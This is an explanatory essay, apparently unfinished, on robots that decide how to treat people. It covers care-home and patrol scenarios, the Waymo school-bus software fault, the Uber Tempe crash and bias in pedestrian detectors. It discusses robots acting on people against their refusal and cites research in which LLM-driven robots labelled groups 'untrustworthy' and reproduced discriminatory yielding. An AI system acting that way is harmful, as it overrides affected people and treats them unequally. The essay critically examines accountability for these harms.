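# Robots that decide how to treat people: the concern, the technology and the accountability

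## What it means for a robot to decide how to treat a person

Most robots that work in factories, warehouses, hospitals, streets and homes handle objects, but a smaller number act on people by lifting a patient, guiding someone along a corridor or stopping a stranger at a gate. When such a robot chooses a movement by itself, it has in effect decided how to treat a person, who may never have asked for it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers all study this problem but use the same words differently, so the terms need defining first.

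### Robot, autonomy, decision

There is no agreed definition of a robot. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) takes its working definition from a common starting point, the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard defines a robot as a mechanism with powered moving parts that is programmable in two or more axes (independent directions of movement), has a degree of autonomy, and moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. Autonomy here means only the ability to perform those tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention.

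The definition excludes pure software, so a chatbot or a voice assistant is not a robot. It also excludes the 3D printer, which moves but follows its program whatever happens around it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A robotic eating aid, one of the roadmap's examples, may contain no AI.

The definition has no clear boundary. The same roadmap describes robots as ranging from teleoperated to fully autonomous, yet a machine that a human steers throughout has very little autonomy in the ISO sense. In *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the report of the 2023 seminar that led to the later article, Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that present technology and regulation allow only limited autonomy, which makes it hard to say what the word refers to.

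A robot decides, in the limited sense used here, when it selects one action among several and no human chose that action at that moment. The robot need not be conscious, want anything or understand what is happening to the person. A robot vacuum that meets a chair leg and turns left has decided in this sense, because the people who wrote its software, bought it and started it did not choose the left turn.

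Whether a robot decides how to treat a person depends on which choice is meant. A carer may choose the task and leave the robot to choose the route, the speed and where to put its hand. Waiting is also a choice, because a robot that stands still in a doorway until the person inside gives up has done something to her.

People tend to read more into the word "decide" than the thin definition includes. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that people respond to a physical body as a quasi-social actor when it moves by itself towards an apparent goal, and that designers of social robots strengthen this tendency by making their machines look and behave like humans. Someone being led down a corridor by a humanoid may well feel that it wants her to come, though the thin definition gives her no reason to think so.

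### Remote control, supervised autonomy, full autonomy

Under remote control, a human chooses each movement and the machine carries it out. With the da Vinci surgical system, for example, a surgeon sits at a console and the instruments inside the patient follow the surgeon's hands. The robot decides almost nothing, even though it operates inside a person's body.

Under supervised autonomy, the robot chooses its own movements, but a human who is watching, or at least within reach, can step in. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, mention four-legged "robot dogs", now in early production, that patrol oil refineries on automated inspections. Boston Dynamics' Spot, a well-known machine of this type, can walk an inspection route by itself, and a human can take the controls if something goes wrong.

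Full autonomy means that no human approves or watches the individual action. For example, a Waymo taxi with nobody in the driver's seat brakes for a pedestrian on its own. The driving is fully autonomous but the whole service is not, since remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck.

These labels apply better to a task at a given moment than to a machine. A humanoid could walk down a corridor autonomously and then switch to a remote human's control for the difficult task of gripping an object, and the person in front of it would have no way to tell that control had changed.

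The middle arrangement, semi-supervision, is probably the most relevant. Michael Milford, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, argued in a 2023 talk included in Fisher and colleagues' report that unsupervised systems would probably make up only a subset of deployments, partly because of what robots can do and partly because of how organisations run them. He expected much of the rest to be semi-supervised. Interact Analysis' market-research release *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) similarly forecasts that near-term humanoid deployments will be mostly semi-autonomous, and that some tasks will still need fixed rules or a human at the controls. If these forecasts are right, the typical robot that decides something about a person will have a human supervisor who did not make the decision but could perhaps have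 stopped it.

### User, deployer, operator, affected person

One person usually chooses, uses and controls an ordinary tool, but robots split these roles among different parties. The user gives the robot its task. The deployer is the organisation, such as a care home or a police force, that puts it to work among people. The operator supervises it or controls it remotely while it works. The affected person is the human the robot acts on, who may or may not be its user. A robot acts on a person when the object of its action is that person's body, movement, liberty or access to something, whoever ordered the action.

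The first example is a robot vacuum. The householder bought it, starts it and frees it when it gets stuck, so one person fills every role and no organisation is involved. If the vacuum runs into a visitor's ankle, the visitor becomes an affected person, but only by accident, because the vacuum's task is to clean the floor.

A robot that turns a patient in bed is different because it works on the patient's body. A nurse starts it and stays to watch, so she is both user and operator. The hospital is the deployer. The patient is the affected person, and may be asleep, confused or in pain. If the patient presses the button herself, the robot makes the same movement, but she is also the user, and the hospital can now cite her request.

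With a patrol robot the roles separate completely. A shopping centre hires one to go round its car park at night. It rolls up to a man sitting on a step and plays a message telling him to leave. The shopping centre is the deployer, a guard at a screen in another building is the operator, and the user, if the word fits anybody, is the manager who set the route. The man is the affected person and nothing else. He has signed no contract and had no training, and he may not know whose robot it is. (Police forces raise harder versions of this case.)

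Other kinds of robot can also put people in his position. Araiza-Illan and colleagues give the example of a pizza-delivery robot, which has to share the pavement with people who haven't ordered from it, such as people pushing prams, children on their own and people who have trouble walking. The roadmap also points out that ending an encounter with a robot is harder than uninstalling an app, and that even a switched-off robot still takes up space.

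### A resident who does not want to go to lunch

In a hypothetical case, a care assistant tells a care-home robot at half past twelve to bring a resident to lunch. The robot goes to her room, announces that lunch is ready and takes hold of her forearm to help her out of her chair. She says no and pulls her arm away.

The care assistant is the user, the care home is the deployer, and the resident is the affected person. The operator is whoever is responsible for supervising the robot during that shift, possibly the same care assistant, who is by now busy in the dining room. Rachman and colleagues open their article in an imagined care home in 2036, but the residents there are users who give the orders themselves. One asks for her bed to be made and for water for her pills. In the lunch case, someone else gives the order and the resident's first response is to refuse.

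What the robot does next, and who answers for it, depends on seven stages:

1. Detection. The robot has to register that there is a person in the chair and that she is the right one. A moment later it has to register that her arm is moving away.
2. Planning. Software turns "bring her to lunch" into steps, typically with one model that plans and another that produces the movements.
3. Rules. Written rules, or a separate check on each proposed action, may forbid some of those steps. Holding on to her arm could be one of them.
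4. Contact. The robot's hand closes on her forearm with a certain force.
5. Refusal. She has said no. The robot can let go, ask again, wait or carry on.
6. Handover. The robot stops, or passes the matter to a human, assuming that one is free to take it.
7. Accountability. Afterwards somebody has to answer for the bruise, or for the missed meal.

A real machine runs several of these at once. A failure at one stage also disables those after it. If the robot's sensors don't detect the pull of her arm and its microphones don't pick up the word "no", its software has no refusal to respond to. The last stage has two entries because letting go is not always right. A resident with diabetes who skips lunch may also come to harm.

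### How far deployment has gone

Very few of the robots at work in late 2026 could attempt the lunch task. Rachman and colleagues observe that most deployed robots are still single-purpose industrial units that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars, and that the more versatile AI-driven machines are still glitchy. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day.

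*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics, puts the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of robots for use outside the factory at almost 250,000 professional machines, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and about 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household ones. Sales of surgical robots, which do act on people, came to 8,400. The federation takes its service-robot figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry, so true sales are presumably higher.

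Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, get most of the attention but are a tiny part of this population. The federation counts about 7,000 for 2025, including only full-size machines taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional use. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) adds that the count excludes consumer and military humanoids, and that a machine must look human-like and operate autonomously to qualify but doesn't need legs. The autonomy requirement seems inconsistent with the federation's own remark that most current humanoid applications are specialised and often need a human at the controls. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 shipped that year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations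 Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher figure, and Interact Analysis counts more than 20,000 produced. The totals differ partly because some count robots produced and others count robots shipped, sold or installed.

The 2026 counts also disagree, but all are well above those for 2025. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global's figure of about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. In Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), a Chinese industry body claims over 40,000 from China alone, about double what the two research firms found for the entire world. Without a published counting rule, that claim deserves little weight. Counterpoint's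 most recent figures, reported in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), are over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the year so far.

Figures beyond that are projections. Counterpoint's August projection for the whole of 2026 was more than 50,000 humanoids, and Smart Analytics Global's was around 60,000. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000, and the Reuters report gives Bank of America's as 90,000. By Counterpoint's count, reaching 50,000 would take about 12,000 more machines in the last quarter, which looks easy. Reaching 82,000 would take about 44,000, nearly three times the third quarter's total, so the two highest projections will probably prove too high unless they use a much wider definition. Longer-term forecasts differ even more. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoid shipments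 in 2030, while Interact Analysis expects shipments for real-world applications to pass 700,000 only by 2035, with no large-scale commercial turning point before 2032. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, recently put robots in daily life 5 to 10 years away, and said that three years earlier he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime".

Shipment figures are also a poor measure of how much work robots do. Interact Analysis found that only around 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly small trials. The rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, data production and research still made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, but Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. Both can be right if "commercial"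 includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events, but neither firm's published summary makes this clear.

Robots that handle a human body are even rarer. Global Times reported that an exhibitor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August showed a machine called the WeiLong M2 transferring casualties. A trade-fair demonstration is weak evidence of how well a robot can handle a frightened or unwilling person.

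Where the use of humanoids is growing matters more for the resident's case than the totals, because a theme park, unlike a factory, cannot train everyone who comes near its robots. IT之家 reports that most of the third-quarter increase came from humanoids that serve and guide the public in parks, shops and reception areas, while factory and warehouse use remained at the proof-of-concept stage. The manufacturer AgiBot alone was expected to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year.

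## Why acting on a person differs from serving a user

If the care-home robot goes to the wrong room, the care assistant who sent it can correct it or stop using it, but the resident did not ask for the robot and may have no way to send it back. This difference matters more as robots choose more of their own actions. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Human-robot interaction is coming. Are we ready for it?* asks whether machines should be allowed to make value judgements that lead directly to action, using care robots for the elderly as its example.

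As a numbered argument, the concern is this:

1. A user can correct or dismiss a tool, but a person the tool acts on may be unable to.
2. Treating a person rightly takes discretion, reasons she can understand and a chance for her to object.
3. A machine that selects its own action supplies these only if someone built them in.
4. So a machine may decide something about a person when nobody is present who owes her an explanation.

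### Testing the premises

A passenger who dislikes driverless taxis can book another ride, but other people affected by the cars may have no way to dismiss them. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away while the buses were running. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company agreed to a recall but would not suspend the service. Atlanta's school district had the same problem, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

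Users are not always free to leave either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes customers who have adapted their data, working routines and staff skills to one supplier and can no longer switch cheaply. A care home that has cut its night staff because it has robots may be in that position. But the care home at least chose the robots and has a contract it can dispute.

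The claim about discretion, reasons and objection is too strong. A robot that moves aside for someone in a corridor doesn't owe her reasons, and one that pulls her out of the path of a falling shelf has no time to hear objections. Marciniak is more careful, recommending that every person "materially affected" by an AI-supported decision should have an identifiable human decision-maker, intelligible reasons, the relevant evidence and a way to appeal. The word "materially" excludes trivial cases, and in an emergency the reasons can come afterwards.

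Araiza-Illan and colleagues propose that when interests conflict, a robot should behave in ways that everyone affected has sufficient reason to accept, even when it overrides their own interests. This standard is weaker than requiring consent but stricter than requiring physical safety. A resident might have sufficient reason to accept a robot that wakes her for medicine she dislikes. It is hard to see why she should accept one that pulls her out of a chair to keep lunch on schedule.

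The third premise rests on an easily overlooked difference between people and machines, which is that people can respond to needs nobody listed as part of their task. A care assistant who goes to fetch the resident can see that she is upset, ask why, and come back without her. *EPSRC principles of robotics* (Boddington, 2017) imagines a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink and never spills or scalds. It does its task perfectly, but the patients drink more, so some wet the bed and staff fit catheters, which can leave patients permanently incontinent. Others fall on the way to the toilet. A nurse holding the cup would probably also have noticed who needed the toilet.

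"Built in" has to cover training as well as programming. A robot that runs on a model trained on large amounts of human writing might let go when someone says no, even if no engineer wrote a rule telling it to. But the care home cannot promise the resident that it will let go until someone has tested whether it does so reliably.

The conclusion depends heavily on the word "present". Somebody nearly always owes an explanation, and in the resident's case it is the care home, but no one is there to give it while the robot's hand is on her arm. If a care assistant is standing next to her, most of the concern disappears. The concern applies fully to the semi-supervised robots that forecasters expect to be typical, because their supervisor is in another room or another city.

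### One fault in every car

Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so one bad rule can lead all of them to mistreat people, whereas a care assistant with bad judgement mistreats only the people he meets.

Using one program in many robots does not necessarily cause more harm on average, but it means that they all share the same errors. If each of 3,067 human drivers has a 1% chance of having learned a wrong rule about school buses, about 31 of them will have learned it. If one program drives 3,067 cars and has the same 1% chance of containing the wrong rule, the expected number of cars with the wrong rule is still about 31 (0.01 × 3,067), but the actual number will be either zero or 3,067. A shared program also removes a remedy for the person affected. A resident who gets a rough human carer can ask for a different one, but a different robot running the same program would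 treat her the same way.

The figure of 3,067 comes from the Waymo case. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo had also designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, explains how this design led to a fault. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

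Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect. The first known incident happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car had new software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. A shared fault causes harm only when circumstances trigger it, so the number of robots with the fault overstates the number of people it affects.

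A child endangered by a car that passes a bus is closer to the visitor whose ankle the robot vacuum hits than to someone a robot acts on in the strict sense. But the case shows how one mistake spread through a fleet and endangered people who were not the company's customers.

It is still unclear whether the fix worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to assess whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said that every car had it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Atlanta's count of nine violations starts in May 2025, before the faulty release, so some of them may have had another cause.

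At least one later incident certainly involved something else. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. One person made that error about one bus, but the whole fleet presumably shared the design that let the car proceed on a wrong answer.

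### "Robots do not decide, their makers do"

Some roboticists would reject the argument at the word "decide". In September 2010 a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science met at a retreat organised by two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Their five rules went online in 2011 as the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them formally. In paraphrase:

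1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of emotion or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
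5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group deliberately wrote these rules for the people who design, sell and use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which the robots themselves must follow. For the last rule, the group suggested a register like Britain's register of car keepers, so that anyone with a grievance would have somewhere to start.

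Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped to draft the principles, argues in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that people identify with robots so readily that they could come to blame a badly made or badly operated robot itself. Companies and governments could then present the robot as responsible in their place. On this view, anyone who says that the robot "decided" to take hold of the resident's arm is starting to excuse the care home.

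Bryson is right about blame, and nothing in the numbered argument makes the robot responsible. But that doesn't mean the makers decided what happens to each person. By Waymo's account, nobody at the company chose to have its cars pass stopped school buses. Engineers had written one feature to be considerate to buses and then changed another, and the two together caused the behaviour. Waymo still had to answer for it, as Bryson would want, but it did so only in a filing months later.

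Boddington sees the principle itself as a reason for concern. If humans are responsible agents and robots are not, then replacing a care assistant with a robot removes a responsible agent. The assistant's responsibilities either move to someone else in the organisation or get overlooked. In the extreme case, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, no human can fairly be blamed. Bryson makes a similar point in her own account of the first rule. She wrote in a 2023 note that in policing one can kill only in self-defence, and robots "have no selves to defend". So a robot that does a human's job may not have all the permissions the human had.

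The objection therefore does not remove the concern, although it does rule out the mistake of blaming the robot. The resident's problem would also be the same if robots always remained tools. *Robots are not just tools* (2017), another commentary on the principles, may be right that they assume too easily that we know the limits of what is to come, but the concern does not depend on this.

### Airbags and automatic doors

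An airbag hits a person hard without warning them or asking permission, and automatic doors open and close on people all day. Hardly anyone thinks these machines wrong people by taking no account of what they say, so it cannot always be wrong for a machine to act on a person without using discretion or giving them a chance to object.

This objection is correct, so the concern must be narrower. The definition of a robot does not do much to exclude airbags, because an airbag, unlike a 3D printer, responds to what happens around it. The more important difference is how much the machine chooses. An airbag has only one action. Engineers decided in advance when it should fire, outsiders can test that decision, and almost everyone in a crash wants the same thing from it.

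Barez (2026) explains in *AI robots can go rogue* that older robots ran fixed code, whereas a newer one told to clean up a kitchen spill may interpret the particular room and invent a plan on the spot. Nobody can approve that plan beforehand, because it does not exist yet. Barez also points out that tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so approving the movement in advance would not be enough.

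The remaining concern is about machines that choose among many actions, for people who may want different things. It applies to a door that uses a camera to decide who may come in, but not to one that opens for anybody. It also excludes some robots, such as a bed that turns a patient through one fixed movement when the nurse presses a button.

### Human carers and officers are often worse

A robot should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, some of whom are biased, tired or cruel. A resident may be alone at night with a carer who loses his temper. The discretion that lets a kind carer make an exception also lets a prejudiced one make exceptions only for people he likes. A robot need not lose its temper or have favourites, and sometimes its lack of human qualities is an advantage. Boddington accepts that a robot that helps patients use the toilet may protect their privacy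 and dignity better than a person could.

The school-bus cases offer some support. In the January incident, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo claims to be safer than human drivers around school buses and refers to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Comparing that figure with the at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars proves little without knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Blad reports another comparison, from a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model of an attentive human driver predicted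 an impact at about 14 mph. The model is Waymo's own, though the company describes it as peer-reviewed.

The concern is about what the affected person can do about her treatment. This objection would nearly settle the matter for some tasks if the concern were instead that robots treat people worse than humans do. She can argue with a bad human carer, colleagues can step in, and a decent carer can refuse a cruel instruction. Some people worry about replacing soldiers with robots because soldiers can also refuse such instructions. A robot may give her none of these protections, even if it is gentler on average. How much she loses depends on what protections she had before, and she may lose very little where overworked staff already ignore her.

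Marciniak suggests that care robots can strengthen older people's independence, and that the danger comes when institutions use them mainly to reduce staffing. If a robot does the lifting while a care assistant talks to the resident, the assistant can hear her object, but nobody is there to hear her if the robot has replaced the assistant.

### A machine may be easier to audit

Waymo identified the software release that triggered a fault in its cars, described the mechanism and sent a correction to every car in less than two weeks. Because the cars ran the same software, the fault spread across the fleet, but this also made it possible to find and fix. Nobody can inspect a carer's prejudice that way or correct it in every carer within weeks. A regulator could also put a robot through thousands of staged refusals before it met any residents, which no care home could do with a new employee.

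This is the strongest reply to the argument from scale, and part of that argument supports it. But it works only if someone outside the company can check the company's account. Waymo owned all the cars, held the data and wrote the explanation, but Austin's school district could challenge that explanation because cameras on its buses recorded violations after the fix. A resident's bedroom will probably have no independent camera, and she may have good reasons not to want one.

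Auditors also have to know what to look for. Boddington warns that formal audits of a hospital may miss part of what its lower-grade staff do, because much of that work looks mundane and nobody has written it down. An audit of the drinking robot would count spills and scalds and find none. A robot that invents its plans on the spot is also less consistent than the objection assumes, so a thousand passed tests are weaker evidence of how it will behave in the next room than they would be for a machine with fixed code.

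Even a perfect audit happens before or after the encounter. It could reduce the number of residents whom robots pull out of chairs, and it could establish later why a robot pulled this resident out of hers, but it would not give her anybody to argue with while it was happening.

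## How a robot detects and classifies the person in front of it

When the care-home robot enters the resident's room, its sensors record light, distance and sound. The robot uses these recordings to work out that she is there and what she is doing, in a series of steps that roboticists call perception. Each step uses the output of the one before, so the conclusions that matter most to the resident depend on the most guesses.

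### Sensors

A camera measures the light that reaches it from each direction. Lidar measures distance by timing how long laser light takes to bounce back, and radar does the same with radio waves. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 carried 11 cameras, eight radars, a lidar unit and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors, according to the NTSB's crash report. Indoor robots usually carry fewer sensors. The self-driving wheelchair in *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) follows people and recognises gestures with a depth camera, which records both colour and distance for each point in the image. A robot that holds people normally also has force sensors in its joints or hands.

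All of these readings are measurements, which can be noisy. Guesswork begins when software classifies some of them as coming from a person.

### Detection and the confidence threshold

Most robots find people in an image using a detector, a neural network trained on many images in which humans drew a box around every person. For each new image, the detector produces boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software ignores any box that scores below it.

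A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more people. The usual measure of missed people is the miss rate:

miss rate = people missed ÷ (people missed + people found)

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, containing about 195,000 pedestrians. ALFNet missed 7% of them at a confidence threshold of 0, 44% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.75, while Cascade R-CNN missed 1%, 8% and 11%. The miss rates are lowest at 0 only because the software then accepts every box, including random guesses. A miss rate therefore means little without its threshold, and a threshold that suits one detector can make another miss most pedestrians.

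A robot that works close to people should probably have a low threshold for deciding that something is a person. Stopping for a coat on a chair delays it by a few seconds, but failing to stop for a person under the coat may break her wrist. However, a robot that stops for every coat will take too long to get people to lunch, and the staff will soon want a higher threshold.

Good test results often come from easy conditions. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) describes a device for people with impaired vision that detected 91% of the people in an indoor test, and 94% of its "person" detections were correct. Those people were standing in controlled lighting. A resident slumped in an armchair with a blanket over her legs is harder to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or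 upper body.

### Who gets missed

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images and found that the detectors missed, on average, 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight did worse on children. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. This is probably because children are smaller, so the detector has fewer pixels to use. At night the average miss rate for children rose to 63%, though the images contained only 591 children, few of them at night. The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

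The study's first version reported that detectors were 7.52 percentage points better at detecting light-skinned people than dark-skinned people. King's College London publicised this result, and Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* repeated it. In the revised version, the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 points, a difference that is not statistically significant. The study therefore no longer supports the claim that driverless cars are worse at detecting darker-skinned pedestrians. The age gap hardly changed, from 19.67 points to 20.14.

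The study tested research detectors on single camera images. Commercial robotaxis combine cameras with other sensors, so the results cannot show how often a robotaxi fails to detect a child.

The revision also doesn't settle the question of skin colour for other robots. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, and found that face detection was notably worse for Black people. Leaving Black faces out of the training images also widened the disparity more than leaving out any other group. The two results are compatible because finding a face and finding a body are different tasks. A care robot may well have to do both, because it needs to identify which resident is in the chair.

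Annotators in both studies had to guess at least some personal characteristics from the images. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) instead presents 10,318 images of 1,981 people who consented to this use and described themselves. Models performed worse on older people, a bias that the researchers say nobody had documented before. Their shorter summary, *FHIBE*, adds that models also tended to do better on lighter-skinned people, though results varied by model and task. The recorded ages run from 18 to 75, so the collection cannot be used to test the finding about children, and many care-home residents are older than anyone in it.

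Mobility aids cause a different error. Widely used driving datasets put pedestrians in one class, whether or not they use a wheelchair or cane. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park and trained seven detectors to tell them apart. They scored each detector by average precision, which combines missed people and false alarms across thresholds into one percentage. YOLOX, one of the best, scored 89% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66% for pedestrians without an aid and 16% for cane users. No detector scored above 27% for cane users.

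The detectors often found a cane user but missed the cane, probably because it is so thin, and confused the person with other pedestrians. A robot with this fault might avoid hitting an old man with a cane but not allow him the extra time he needs to move. The detectors could perform worse in real use, since the volunteers were graduate students acting the part.

### Tracking, and the crash in Tempe

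Tracking software links detections from frame to frame, which lets a robot calculate where someone is heading and how fast. It gives each person a number, which should stay the same throughout. In one of Liu and colleagues' test videos, which had 35 identities to follow, the trackers created between 407 and 1,543. A new number can mean that the software has lost the record of the person's earlier movements.

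The Tempe crash shows what can follow from such a loss. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car, driving itself at about 44 mph, first detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The NTSB reconstructed what its software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
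| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

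The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle in a lane would normally continue along it. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the past positions. It also gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

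The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her speed, but only if it had kept the same classification for long enough.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, it was too late to avoid her, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit her at about 39 mph. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show.

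Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. Fortune (2019) reported the company's claim that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's estimate is plausible because the sensors had detected her in time, the system recorded no sensor failure, and the error was in what the software inferred from the sensor readings.

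### Age, posture and intention

Once a robot has found and tracked someone, its software may estimate the person's age, posture or next move. In Tempe, the software mislabelled Herzberg and based its prediction of her movement largely on that label. Posture can provide better evidence, but it is still indirect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used joint angles to separate people who were probably walking from people who were probably standing, and counted anyone with a knee bent by more than 12 degrees as walking. That is a reasonable way to sort 195,000 pedestrians in still images, but it would also count someone leaning on a wall with one knee bent as walking.

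Age estimates have a similar weakness. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on adults estimate children's ages poorly, and that accuracy falls sharply for adolescents. A robot with a special rule for under-16s would therefore judge age least reliably near the cutoff.

Working out what strangers intend is harder still. The 2026 wheelchair project lists this as something its sensors could support later, and its experiments ran with nobody in the chair. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, found that some language models labelled certain groups "untrustworthy", a trait that no sensor measures. Detecting everyone equally well would not guarantee equal treatment, since *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian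 Yielding* (2026) finds that a model can reproduce human prejudice when deciding whom to give way to.

### Looking for a rare threat

Suppose that a patrol robot looks for "suspicious" behaviour among 10,000 passers-by, of whom 5 are real threats. Its detector catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The expected numbers are:

- correct alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100
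- share of alarms that are right: 4.5 ÷ 104.5 ≈ 4%

The robot raises about 104 alarms, of which 4 or 5 are right, so about 96% of the people it flags are no threat. Real threats are so rare that even a 1% error rate among harmless people produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 2,200. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would probably also miss more of the five real threats.

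This calculation overstates the robot's accuracy because it assumes that "suspicious" has a clear meaning. The software can measure behaviour such as pacing or standing in one place for ten minutes, but people do both while waiting for a lift home. The same people may also set off false alarms repeatedly. For example, a man whose injured hip gives him an unusual walk could trigger one every evening.

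The same error rates would have very different results in a care home. Suppose that residents refuse help on one occasion in five, and that a detector catches 90% of refusals and wrongly reports one on 1% of the other occasions. Over 10,000 occasions it would raise 1,800 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 200 refusals. Those missed refusals are the main worry with a care robot, unlike a patrol robot, where the main worry is flagging innocent people. This is a good reason to set the care robot's threshold low.

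### Consent, fear, pain and reasons

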